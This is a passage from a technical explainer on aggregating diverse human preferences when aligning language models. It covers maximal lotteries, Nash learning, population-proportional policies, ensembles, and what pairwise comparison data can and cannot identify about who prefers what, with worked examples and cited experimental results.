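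However many people there are, some policy has a rank of at least $1/e$, about 37%, for all of them. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass always does, because any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. That policy is the same whatever people prefer, so the algorithm searches for the highest rank that a single policy can reach for everyone. The search is fast once the volumes are known. Finding the policy that the most people consider the best possible is NP-hard, even approximately.

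Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where a system can monitor one of five warehouses at a time and each person cares about particular warehouses. They randomly chose the scale of each person's penalties. The Gini index measures inequality and is zero when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's rewards.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
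|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off person | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

This comparison favours the rank-based rules because the sum and the worst-off rule had to use rewards on arbitrary scales, while both measures of success used rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The comparison shows how much arbitrary scales can harm those two rules, but not whether the rank-based rules would still do better if the rewards were rescaled first.

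The method is also hard to apply to language models. A random policy over all possible texts would write gibberish, so every sensible policy would rank near 100% for everyone. Engineers could rank responses against samples from the starting model instead, but the ranks would then depend on what that model tends to write.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in a majority comparison. For a fixed prompt, let $M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$ be the margin by which people prefer $y$ to $y'$. A distribution $p$ is a maximal lottery if

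$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every distribution } q$$

According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965 and Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984. Linear programming finds them efficiently.

If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery gives it probability one, so in the example X wins and group B gets nothing. The lottery mixes responses only when no response beats all the others. Suppose 70% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 55% prefer c to a. The lottery then gives a 29%, b 14% and c 57%. These are the probabilities of choosing each response, not shares of people. Each is proportional to the margin between the other two responses, so c gets the most even though its win is the narrowest.

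*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a model with random preferences, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Even so, lotteries may not usually mix responses, because one response can still beat everything in the cycle. Real preferences are also less random than the model assumes.

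Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries partly because the method needs only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of a response don't affect the outcome and that the rule has the lowest possible distortion under Bradley-Terry choices. But near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are, and so can small changes in the population. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses lotteries to compare AI models, gives an example with two language groups in which a slight change in the groups' proportions shifts the lottery, even though the majority still favours the same option in every pair.

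Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the same idea into a training method. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other. The policy they look for is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For one prompt and no drift penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so training approximates the solution by having the policy compete against an opponent. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, so engineers don't need to store earlier versions.

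Munos and colleagues argue that the result reflects diversity, using an example with three types of people who each care about only one pair of responses. One type prefers the second response to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and the last prefers the third to the second. When the types are equally common, each response gets a probability of one third. If one type becomes slightly rarer, the probabilities shift slightly, while RLHF without a drift penalty switches to a single response. The probabilities match the sizes of the types, but this is not proportional representation, because each response's probability equals the share of people who have no opinion about it.

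*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) skips policy training. Its algorithms draw $N$ responses from the starting model, compare them in pairs and approximate the lottery over that sample. One algorithm solves a linear program, and another uses a series of simple updates instead. A sample of 100 responses has 4,950 pairs, but an ensemble of eight reward models needs only 800 scores to determine the preference shares for all of them. If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, the lottery is the same as the population's would be, regardless of how the ensemble's members divide up the population.

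### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues look for a single policy with four properties, including the proportionality standard described earlier. As before, $w_y$ is the fraction of people who rank response $y$ first.

1. Monotonicity: if people move a response up their rankings, its probability doesn't fall.
2. Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets at least as much probability.
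3. Population-proportional alignment: the ratio $\pi(y)/w_y$ stays above some positive level, which may depend on the population.
4. Population-bounded manipulability: if all the people with the same favourite misreport their preferences together, the favourite's probability is at most $\gamma_1 w_y + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$. Only a group that contains everyone can make its favourite certain.

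The Borda rule and maximal lotteries both fail the third and fourth criteria. Picking a person at random and producing that person's favourite satisfies all four, but it requires knowing people's favourites, which pairwise shares don't determine.

They do set a limit, however. Everyone who ranks $y$ first prefers it to every rival, so $w_y$ can't exceed

$$u_y = \min_{y' \ne y} P(y \succ y')$$

The algorithm computes these limits, $u_y$, and gives each response a probability proportional to its limit, $\pi(y) = u_y / \sum_{y'} u_{y'}$. Every ratio $\pi(y)/w_y$ is then at least $1/\sum_{y'} u_{y'}$, a bound that designers can calculate from the comparisons.

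| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rank it first | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Upper limit $u$ | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| Probability in the policy | 38% | 31% | 31% |

The limits add up to 1.45, so each group's favourite gets $1/1.45$, or 69%, of its proportional probability. Y gets 31% although nobody ranks it first, because the comparisons are consistent with a population in which 45% do. With many responses the guarantee can become very weak. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee a ratio above $2/M$ for every population, where $M$ is the number of responses.

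The algorithm also gives a response more probability when the starting model words it in several ways. If the starting model writes ten versions of X and people are evenly split between any two of them, each version has a limit of 0.5. Together they get 85% of the probability instead of 38%, even though nobody's opinion of X has changed. Sampling members by weight avoids this, since group A's member would still produce some version of X 55% of the time.

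The bound on manipulation is

$$\pi'(y) \le \frac{u_y}{u_y + 1 - w_y} \le \frac{1 + w_y}{2}$$

where $\pi'$ is the policy after the group has misreported. The looser limit on the right would let 10% of the population raise their favourite to 55%. The tighter one usually allows much less, only 18% if $u_y$ is 0.2. In the example, group B could raise Z from 31% to 45% by falsely ranking X above Y. That would make the policy exactly proportional. By its own values, though, group B would lose slightly, because Y would disappear and its expected reward would fall from 0.47 to 0.45. The theorem counts only the probability of a group's favourite.

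No rule that is proportional in this sense can always give a majority winner probability one. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, written here as $\kappa$, that makes the probabilities proportional to $u_y e^{\kappa u_y}$. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives the original policy. In the example, X's probability is 62% at $\kappa = 10$ and 99% at $\kappa = 50$.

The experiments used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one language task, the model was asked for a favourite colour out of ten. The others used simulated populations split 80/20 over how expert or how friendly an answer should be. Win rates are against a random choice of film or the original language model, and the last column shows the lowest $\pi(y)/w_y$ for any response.

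| Task | Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional, $\kappa = 0$ | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Colours | Proportional, $\kappa = 0$ | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Expertise | Proportional, $\kappa = 0$ | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Friendliness | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |
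| Friendliness | Proportional, $\kappa = 0$ | 84.0% | 0.50 |

On the film data, the proportional method behaved as the theory predicts, but with a considerably lower win rate. Misreporting gained a group 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but less than 0.1 under the proportional method with $\kappa = 1$.

The language-model results are much weaker than the comparison with DPO suggests. A model that ignored the votes and named all ten colours equally often would have a lowest ratio of at least 0.1, because no colour can be the favourite of more than 100% of people. A model that used each of two styles half the time would have a lowest ratio of 0.625 for a population split 80/20 between them. The trained models fall below both figures. Kim and colleagues call their findings initial evidence, and they used GPT-4.1 to classify the styles, which adds noise.

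A system can represent groups proportionally without choosing at random. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes combining people's scoring functions into one whose rankings agree with each type of voter on a fraction of pairs at least as large as that type's share of the population. If groups A and B, with 55% and 45% of the population, disagreed about everything, the combined function would side with group B on 45% of pairs, spread over many prompts. Since every pair counts equally, group B could win mostly on questions it cares little about.

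### Keeping the members separate

Halpern and colleagues suggest training a policy for each member of the ensemble and deciding case by case how to use the policies. This requires a separate training run for each policy and enough memory to store them all. Eight full policies with 8 billion parameters each, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 128 gigabytes.

The system can run every policy and show the user a slate of answers, which suits open-ended advice and political questions. This requires one generation per ensemble member, and the user has to read them all. In the example, the slate would contain X and Z but not Y. A slate shows the range of opinion but not how common each opinion is, unless the system allocates places by weight or displays the weights. With five places, groups A and B would get three and two, but a 5% view would usually get none. Displaying the weights can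 mislead because a member of a calibrated ensemble may not represent a real group.

Another option is to generate all the answers and then merge them into one consensus statement, which might resemble Y. This loses the proportions between views too, because a single text can't measurably be 55% one view and 45% another, and whoever designs the merging step decides how much each view counts.

Members can also vote on the same candidate responses, which avoids training a policy for each member. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a jury of personalised reward models chooses among responses that a language model has written to cover different moral positions. The choice of voting rule can change the system's behaviour considerably. If 11 jurors have group A's values and 9 have group B's, X wins when each juror votes for its favourite. If each juror instead approves every response it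 scores at 0.5 or higher, Y wins with all 20 votes.

Jury size also affects the outcome. Suppose the system draws a new jury at random for each request and follows the majority's favourite. With one juror, Z wins 45% of the time, which is exactly its share of support. It wins about 38% of the time with nine jurors and 16% with 101. A larger jury samples the population more accurately, but its decisions are closer to majority rule.

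If users say what they want, the system can select the policy that matches them best. It then runs only one policy per request, and in the example everyone gets their favourite. The mix of answers reflects the users rather than the population, so if 80% of users belonged to group A, X would make up 80% of the answers. This works well for a personal assistant, but some decisions affect people other than the user. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as allocating donated kidneys and distributing food, where two people can't each have their preferred rule.

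Sampling a member by weight also runs only one policy per request, and Halpern and colleagues recommend it for creative work, where variety is useful. The system should probably keep the same member for a whole conversation, or it may contradict itself. In the example, sampling gives an average reward of 0.505, compared with 0.55 for always producing X. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the worst-case loss from sampling people's favourites can grow in proportion to the number of responses.

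In return, when each member represents one person's reported preferences, sampling removes the incentive to lie, because a report matters only if the system draws it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for choices between two options whose value to each person is a linear function of known features. Under the same assumptions, a single model can reproduce sampling's average effect on everyone's welfare, so engineers wouldn't need to store a policy for every person.

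An ensemble learned from pooled votes doesn't give the same assurance, because two perfectly calibrated ensembles can produce different results when sampled. Consider an ensemble with weight 0.45 on the ranking Y, X, Z, weight 0.10 on X, Y, Z and weight 0.45 on Z, X, Y. It gives 55% for each of X over Y, X over Z and Y over Z, as groups A and B do. Sampling from it produces X 10% of the time, Y 45% and Z 45%, although 55% of people rank X first and nobody ranks Y first.

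## What do preference shares leave out about who prefers what?

Two populations can have the same preference share on every pair of responses and still have different favourites. For example, in one population, half the people rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. In another, half rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
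| Share preferring a to b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share preferring b to c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share preferring a to c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People who rank a first | 50% | 0% |
| People who rank b first | 0% | 50% |
| People who rank c first | 50% | 50% |

An equally weighted ensemble with one member for each ranking in population 1 is therefore perfectly calibrated to population 2. A system that served population 2 by sampling from that ensemble would produce a and c half the time each, and never b. The people whose favourite is b would always get their second or last choice. More votes of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the calibration error is already zero.

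A property of a population is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Pairwise comparisons that each come from a different person identify every preference share, but not how many people like option b best.

### Opposite rankings cancel

Both populations consist of a ranking and its exact reverse, in equal numbers. Two people with opposite rankings disagree on every pair, so their votes always cancel. With three responses, this cancelling is the only thing that hides people's rankings. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of people who prefer a to b, and let $w_{abc}$ be the fraction who rank the responses a, b, c. Counting who votes for what gives

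$$w_{abc} - w_{cba} = p_{ab} + p_{bc} - 1$$
$$w_{bac} - w_{cab} = p_{ac} - p_{ab}$$
$$w_{acb} - w_{bca} = p_{ac} - p_{bc}$$

The shares therefore determine how far each ranking outnumbers its reverse. Subtracting the sizes of these three differences from 1 gives the fraction of people whose votes cancel. We can't tell from the shares which rankings those people hold.

In the 60/40 population from earlier sections, the differences are 0.6, 0 and −0.4. Their sizes add up to 1, so no votes cancel and only one population fits the shares. This is why the stagewise training procedure ended up with the population's two real rankings. In the population of groups A and B, where 55% rank three responses X, Y, Z and 45% rank them Z, Y, X, the differences are 0.1, 0 and 0. The shares don't determine the rankings of the other 90%, which is how a perfectly calibrated ensemble could produce Y 45% of the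 time although nobody ranks Y first.

Longer lists leave more room for error. Five responses have only 10 preference shares but 120 possible rankings.

Preference shares also leave out how people's preferences on one prompt relate to their preferences on another. Suppose people divide evenly over whether medical answers should be blunt or gentle, and also over whether legal answers should be. The same people might want bluntness in both, or the two preferences might be unrelated, but the shares would be the same either way. Since each member of an ensemble scores responses to every prompt, a calibrated ensemble could contain a member that favours blunt medical answers and gentle legal ones, even if no person has that combination of tastes.

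### Keeping one person's answers together

The problem arises because the data don't show which answers came from the same person, not because each question has only two options. Linked comparisons are two or more comparisons known to come from the same person. If someone compares all three pairs, the linked answers give that person's full ranking.

Two linked comparisons are enough to tell the populations apart. Suppose each person compares a with b and then b with c. Each question on its own still divides both populations evenly, but everyone who prefers b to a also prefers c to b in population 1, and b to c in population 2.

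A best-of-three choice, in which one person picks the best of three responses, contains two linked comparisons. Someone who picks b prefers b to a and also prefers b to c. Together with the preference shares, these choices determine how many people hold each of the six rankings. For example,

$$w_{abc} = p_{bc} - P(\text{b is the best of the three})$$

because anyone who prefers b to c either ranks b first or ranks the responses a, b, c. This gives $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for population 1 and $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for population 2.

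Some developers already collect this information and then discard it. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that training pipelines often convert rankings of several responses into pairwise labels. If these labels go into a common pool without a record of which ranking each came from, developers can no longer tell which labels belong together.

When there are more than three responses, data on how often people choose each one as the best can still leave out which preferences go together. Suppose half of one population ranks four responses a, b, c, d and the other half ranks them b, a, d, c. In a second population, half rank them a, b, d, c and half b, a, c, d. If we offer any two, three or four of these responses, each one is chosen at the same rate in both populations. But the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first population, and d to c in the second. Asking the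 same person to make both comparisons would show this difference.

In principle, a small ensemble could represent such links. If each member copied a randomly drawn person, the earlier sampling bound of $1/(4k)$ would apply to any yes-or-no statement about a person, including "prefers a to b and c to d". But training on pooled votes does not make each member copy a person, so it does not guarantee this bound.

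Learning someone's complete preferences takes many questions. Ranking ten responses can take 22 comparisons, even if the questioner chooses each one based on earlier answers. Researchers have therefore studied how much they can learn from one or two answers per person if they make assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

### Correlated tastes

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that people's rewards for $n$ responses follow a multivariate normal distribution with means $\mu_i$ and covariances $\Sigma_{ij}$. A positive covariance means that people who value one response unusually highly tend to value the other highly too. Each person picks whichever available response has the highest reward. The share of people who prefer response $i$ to response $j$ is then

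$$p_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

They proved that, with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same shares, even after fixing the arbitrary zero point and scale of the rewards. Each share determines only the ratio of a gap in means to a spread, so we can usually change the means slightly and adjust the spreads to compensate. If all the means are equal, every share is 0.5 and the comparisons contain no information about the covariances.

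Best-of-three choices make the covariances visible. With equal means, the standard formula for two correlated normal variables gives

$$P(\text{b is the best of the three}) = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between b's lead over a and b's lead over c. If people's rewards for the three responses are independent and equally spread out, $\rho$ is 0.5 and people choose b a third of the time. If the rewards for b have three times the spread, $\rho$ is 0.9 and people choose b 43% of the time, although every pairwise vote is still a tie. At the extremes, $\rho = -1$ gives 0% and $\rho = 1$ gives 50%, as in populations 1 and 2.

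The general proof begins with three responses. The six possible rankings correspond to six slices of a plane, and their frequencies determine the means and covariances up to a common scale. Two sets of three that share a pair of responses can be put on the same scale, because their values for that pair must match. Repeating this step covers all $n$ responses. The proof obtains the frequencies of the six rankings by combining best-of-three choices with pairwise shares. With only three responses, both are needed, because best-of-three choices supply two independent numbers and the model has four unknowns.

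Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for estimating the means and covariances from people's rankings of three responses. To reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the number of rankings it needs grows roughly as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, and they prove that no method can do much better in terms of $n$ and $\varepsilon$. But the bound also contains the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the frequency of the rarest order of any three responses. Since there are six orders, $\gamma$ cannot exceed 1/6, so this factor is at least $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. The bound therefore shows how the data requirement grows, but it can't be used to decide how many rankings to collect. It also assumes that every possible order is held by some people, which rules out unanimity.

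Their experiments tested whether knowing correlations helps predict an individual's choices. Each model received a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two other items the person preferred. On synthetic data with equal means and random covariances, a correlated model trained on best-of-three choices was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for one trained on pairwise comparisons.

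The improvements on real data were much smaller. The table shows median accuracy on four of the datasets. The logit model extends Bradley-Terry to choices among several items and ignores correlations.

| Dataset | Logit model | Correlated model, pairwise data | Correlated model, best-of-three data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (every person ranked every item) | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
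| Netflix films with over 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| MovieLens films with over 50,000 ratings | 59% | 55% | 59% |

Across all 16 variants tested, training on best-of-three choices beat training the correlated model on pairwise comparisons by one to five percentage points. But it beat the plain logit model only once, on the sushi data. Much of the gain over pairwise training seems to come from avoiding false correlations. On synthetic data with no correlations, the model trained on pairwise comparisons learned false ones, and its results could depend on where training started.

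Correlations mattered more when the researchers chose a menu of two kinds of sushi. They looked for the pair that would give the highest average reward if each person ate whichever they liked better. The logit model picked fatty tuna and tuna, which are both popular with largely the same people. The correlated model trained on best-of-three choices replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people in the test group then found their favourite on the menu. Choosing a slate of answers for a chatbot to show users is the same problem, although none of these experiments used a language model's responses.

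### What one comparison per person can identify

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) represent each person and each response as a list of $d$ numbers. A response has features $\phi$, a person has a preference vector $\theta$ with norm 1, and the person's reward for the response is $\theta \cdot \phi$. If $q$ is the first response's features minus the second's, the person prefers the first when $\theta \cdot q \ge 0$. Ge, Halpern and colleagues assume that, for any direction $q$, researchers can find a pair of responses whose features differ in that direction.

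One comparison per person is enough to identify the average preference vector, $\bar\theta$. To see why, suppose someone answers questions in every possible direction. The directions in which that person prefers the first response form a half-sphere centred on $\theta$, so their average points along $\theta$. The same calculation works for a whole population:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big]$$

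Here $Q(q)$ is the share of people who prefer the first response, the average is over random directions of length one, and $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on $d$. A response's average reward is $\bar\theta \cdot \phi$, so researchers can find the response with the highest welfare without linking any answers. This relies on giving every preference vector the same length, because comparisons don't measure how strongly people feel.

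Single comparisons cannot identify how much people differ from the average. People with preference vectors $\theta$ and $-\theta$ give opposite answers to every question, so their answers cancel out, just as opposite rankings do. Suppose the two features are length and formality. One population is split evenly between people who want long responses and people who want short ones, and another is split evenly between formal and informal. When two responses differ in both features, each population divides evenly between them, so an ensemble with a "long" member and a "short" member would look perfectly calibrated on a population that disagrees only about formality.

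Two linked comparisons solve this. Ask each person to choose between a long formal response and a short informal one, then between a long informal response and a short formal one. People who care about length choose the long response both times or the short one both times. People who care about formality always choose one long and one short response. In general, if $Q(q,q')$ is the share of people who prefer the first response in both comparisons, then

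$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\theta^\top\big] = \frac{1}{c_d^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q,q'}\big[Q(q,q')\,q\,q'^\top\big]$$

The matrix on the left, together with $\bar\theta$, gives the variance of people's rewards for any response. Designers can then penalise responses that please some people but displease others.

Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons from each person identify the entire distribution of preference vectors. A distribution on a sphere is determined by its moments, which are averages of products of the vectors' entries. Single comparisons identify the averages of all products with an odd number of factors, but not those with an even number. Any product with an even number of factors can be split into two products with an odd number, and asking the same person two questions shows how those two vary together.

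This result assumes unlimited data. The number of people needed to estimate the mean is proportional to $d$, as is the number needed for the second moment with two comparisons each, apart from a logarithmic factor. For the fourth moment, the bound grows as $d^2$ with four comparisons per person but as $(d+1)^{14}$ with only two. With ten features, that is 100 compared with about 380 trillion, before multiplying by the other factors. These are upper bounds, so better methods may exist. For now, two comparisons per person look practical for measuring how much people disagree, but not for reconstructing all of their views.

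The assumption that every direction is available is also strong. In a space as large as Llama-3-8B's, which has 4,096 dimensions, some directions may not correspond to any pair of sensible responses. Ge and colleagues leave open what could be learned from people's answers if only some directions were available.

### One graded answer

The same researchers showed how to identify the whole distribution without linking any answers. They ask whether a person strongly prefers the first response, meaning that $\theta \cdot q$ is at least some threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, instead of asking which response the person prefers. One such answer per person is enough for almost every value of $\tau$.

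This works because opposite preferences no longer cancel out. Someone who does not strongly prefer a long response might strongly prefer a short one or might hardly care. In the example, when a long and a short response are equally formal, half of the people who care about length answer "strongly prefer", and none of those who care only about formality do. An ordinary comparison could give an even split in both groups, because people without a preference might choose at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this ambiguity as a separate problem from identifying different types of people, and a more basic one.

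Many datasets already record how strongly people prefer one response to another, so collecting graded answers may be easier than tracking individuals. But the theorem holds only if everyone uses the same threshold, and people surely differ in what they mean by "strongly". Researchers also have to control the exact size of the difference between the two responses. Ge and colleagues give no bound on how many graded answers are needed, because the calculation becomes unstable near certain thresholds.

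### Why choices among three responses help

The theorems of Ge and colleagues are simplest when people always answer consistently. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies people whose choices are partly random. Each person has a linear reward function and chooses a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

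Opposites still cancel in pairwise comparisons, since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$. If half the population has one preference vector and half has its negative, every share is 0.5 whatever the vector is. With three options, the strength of the opposition affects the result. Suppose one half gives three responses rewards of $t$, 0 and $-t$, and the other half gives them $-t$, 0 and $t$. Both halves choose the middle response with probability

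$$\frac{1}{e^{t} + 1 + e^{-t}}$$

This is 33% when $t = 0$, 24% when $t = 1$ and 5% when $t = 3$. All the pairwise shares remain at 0.5.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 economics theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that one choice per person among three or more options identifies the full distribution of preference vectors. The theorem also requires that very extreme preferences be rare enough, that the features of the responses vary freely around zero, and that the options a person sees not depend on that person's preferences. Data from paid annotators who receive random prompts can meet the last condition, but data from ordinary chatbot users probably doesn't, because they write their own prompts and people with different tastes tend to ask different things.

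EM-DPO infers user types by expectation-maximisation and trains a separate policy for each one. The test used simulated users with three personalities, the second of which was the exact opposite of the first. Each user made only one choice, picking the phrase that best suited their personality. The table shows how accurately the best policy for each personality predicted its choices.

| Training | Personality 1 (30% of users) | Personality 2 (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
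|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone (DPO) | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

When accuracy was weighted by group size, EM-DPO with two options matched a single policy at 58.0%, and with three options it reached 60.4%. The pattern fits the theory, but the result was still far below what training with known types achieved. Part of the gain may come from more data, because a choice among three options carries up to 1.58 bits of information and a choice between two carries at most one. A better test would give both versions the same comparisons and remove only the links.

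Chidambaram and colleagues also point out that enough pairwise comparisons from one person would identify that person's preference vector. This requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features, which would be 4,096 for a linear reward on Llama-3-8B's representation. In another of their tests, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 two-option questions, and each user's answers were linked. EM-DPO came within 2.5 percentage points of the accuracy achieved with known countries, but so did a single policy for everyone, so the links had little room to improve accuracy.

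### When pairwise shares are enough

The results so far do not mean that pairwise shares can never reveal different types of people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, consider a population with exactly two types, each of which follows its own Bradley-Terry model. If a fraction $\alpha$ belongs to the first type, the share preferring $i$ to $j$ is

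$$p_{ij} = \alpha\,\sigma\big(r_1(i) - r_1(j)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma\big(r_2(i) - r_2(j)\big)$$

They proved that with five or more responses, the shares almost always determine both sets of rewards and the size of each type, though not which type is listed first. Five is the natural minimum because the model has $2n - 1$ unknowns for $n$ responses, and the shares give $n(n-1)/2$ equations. Four responses give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten equations for nine.

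Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so the proof uses algebraic geometry. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the equations as polynomials and showed that if these have exactly two solutions for one suitable set of rewards, they have exactly two for almost all sets. The researchers then checked one set by computer. The two solutions describe the same population with the types swapped.

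"Almost always" excludes special cases whose total probability is zero if rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. One such case is two equally large groups with opposite rewards. Populations close to a special case are still identifiable, but they can require a very large amount of data. Suppose 52% of people give three responses rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the other 48% have the opposite rewards. The preference shares for all three pairs are then between 50% and 52%. It would take about 74,000 votes on each pair to detect, at two standard errors, that a single Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. The human datasets described earlier have about four to eight votes per pair.

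The theorem also depends on the assumed form of the noise. As in the earlier example of mistaken votes, if a quarter of people have reversed preferences, the shares are the same as if a quarter of the recorded choices were random errors. The theorem excludes such errors by assuming that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. This assumption is hard to defend for real annotators, who get tired or misread responses. Linked comparisons could distinguish the two cases, because people with opposed values answer consistently, while random errors are scattered among everyone.

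Zhang and colleagues' result covers only two types, and they do not provide an efficient method for learning them. Earlier research covers more than two types, but it uses complete rankings, which link all of a person's preferences. In their 2026 survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues still describe mixtures of these models as notoriously difficult to analyse. Zhang and colleagues' result also helps little with pairwise calibrated ensembles, because calibration does not use the information about noise that makes the two types identifiable.

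### The cost of richer feedback

Researchers can recover some of the missing information in several ways, and each makes different demands on annotators.

| Question put to each person | Responses to read | Possible answers | Must the collector link separate answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | 2 | No |
| One graded comparison | 2 | 2 | No |
| Best of three | 3 | 3 | No |
| Ranking of three | 3 | 6 | No |
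| Two comparisons of separate pairs | 4 | 4 | Yes |

A ranking of three responses does well by this measure because it takes only 50% more reading than a pairwise comparison but has six possible answers instead of two. It also includes the best-of-three choice and all three pairwise comparisons. However, annotators may find ranking harder, especially when responses are long, and tired annotators make more mistakes. A ranking also links preferences only within one prompt. To learn whether people who want blunt medical answers also want blunt legal ones, researchers must link each person's answers across prompts or assume a common structure such as Ge and colleagues' preference vectors.

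If annotators already answer many questions, recording which answers came from the same person requires no extra labelling. Ge and colleagues say that collectors of preference data typically discard annotator identifiers, so the easiest improvement may be to keep them. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even minimal information about annotators can substantially improve a policy trained directly on their preferences.

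Linking is harder when the feedback comes from volunteers. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) notes that a January 2024 dataset from Arena, a website where users vote between responses from two AI models, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of about 2.7 votes each, which could be enough for one linked pair per user but not for a detailed picture of anyone's preferences. Many users may have voted only once.

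Some goals require asking each person the same question more than once. Aiyer and Shao want to rank AI models by their average value to users, without assuming that different users' preferences are related. They therefore ask each person to compare the same two models on the same task several times. With a simple method, the number of repetitions needed grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two models' average values. The best methods need only about $\log(1/\Delta)$, and no method can improve on that rate. For a gap of 0.01, that means about 5 repetitions instead of 10,000, before constant factors. However, one of their methods varies the number of repetitions at random, and it needs only a constant number on average, however small the gap is.

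Linked answers also create a privacy risk, because a long series of them can identify a person. Twenty questions with two options each have more than a million possible answer patterns, so many people in a typical dataset could have a unique one. Even if names were removed, someone who knew a few of a person's opinions might find that person's record and learn the rest, including views on religion or politics.

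The risk is much smaller with two linked comparisons per person, since each pair of questions has only four combinations of answers. Collectors could give each annotator a new random code for every two questions, count how many people gave each combination, and then delete the codes. They could publish the counts as long as no group was too small. Best-of-three choices and rankings of three don't need codes, because a single answer already links several comparisons by the same person.

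## What is lost when comparisons do not record how strongly people feel?

Suppose 70% of people value a response $y$ above a response $y'$ by 1, and the other 30% value $y'$ above $y$ by 4. Welfare, the average over people of how much each values a response, is 0.5 higher for $y'$, because $0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.5$. But if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, $y$ wins more than half of the comparisons:

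$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 \approx 0.517$$

The sigmoid flattens out as preferences get stronger. A preference of strength 1 moves a person's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split, and a preference of strength 4 moves them only 48 points.

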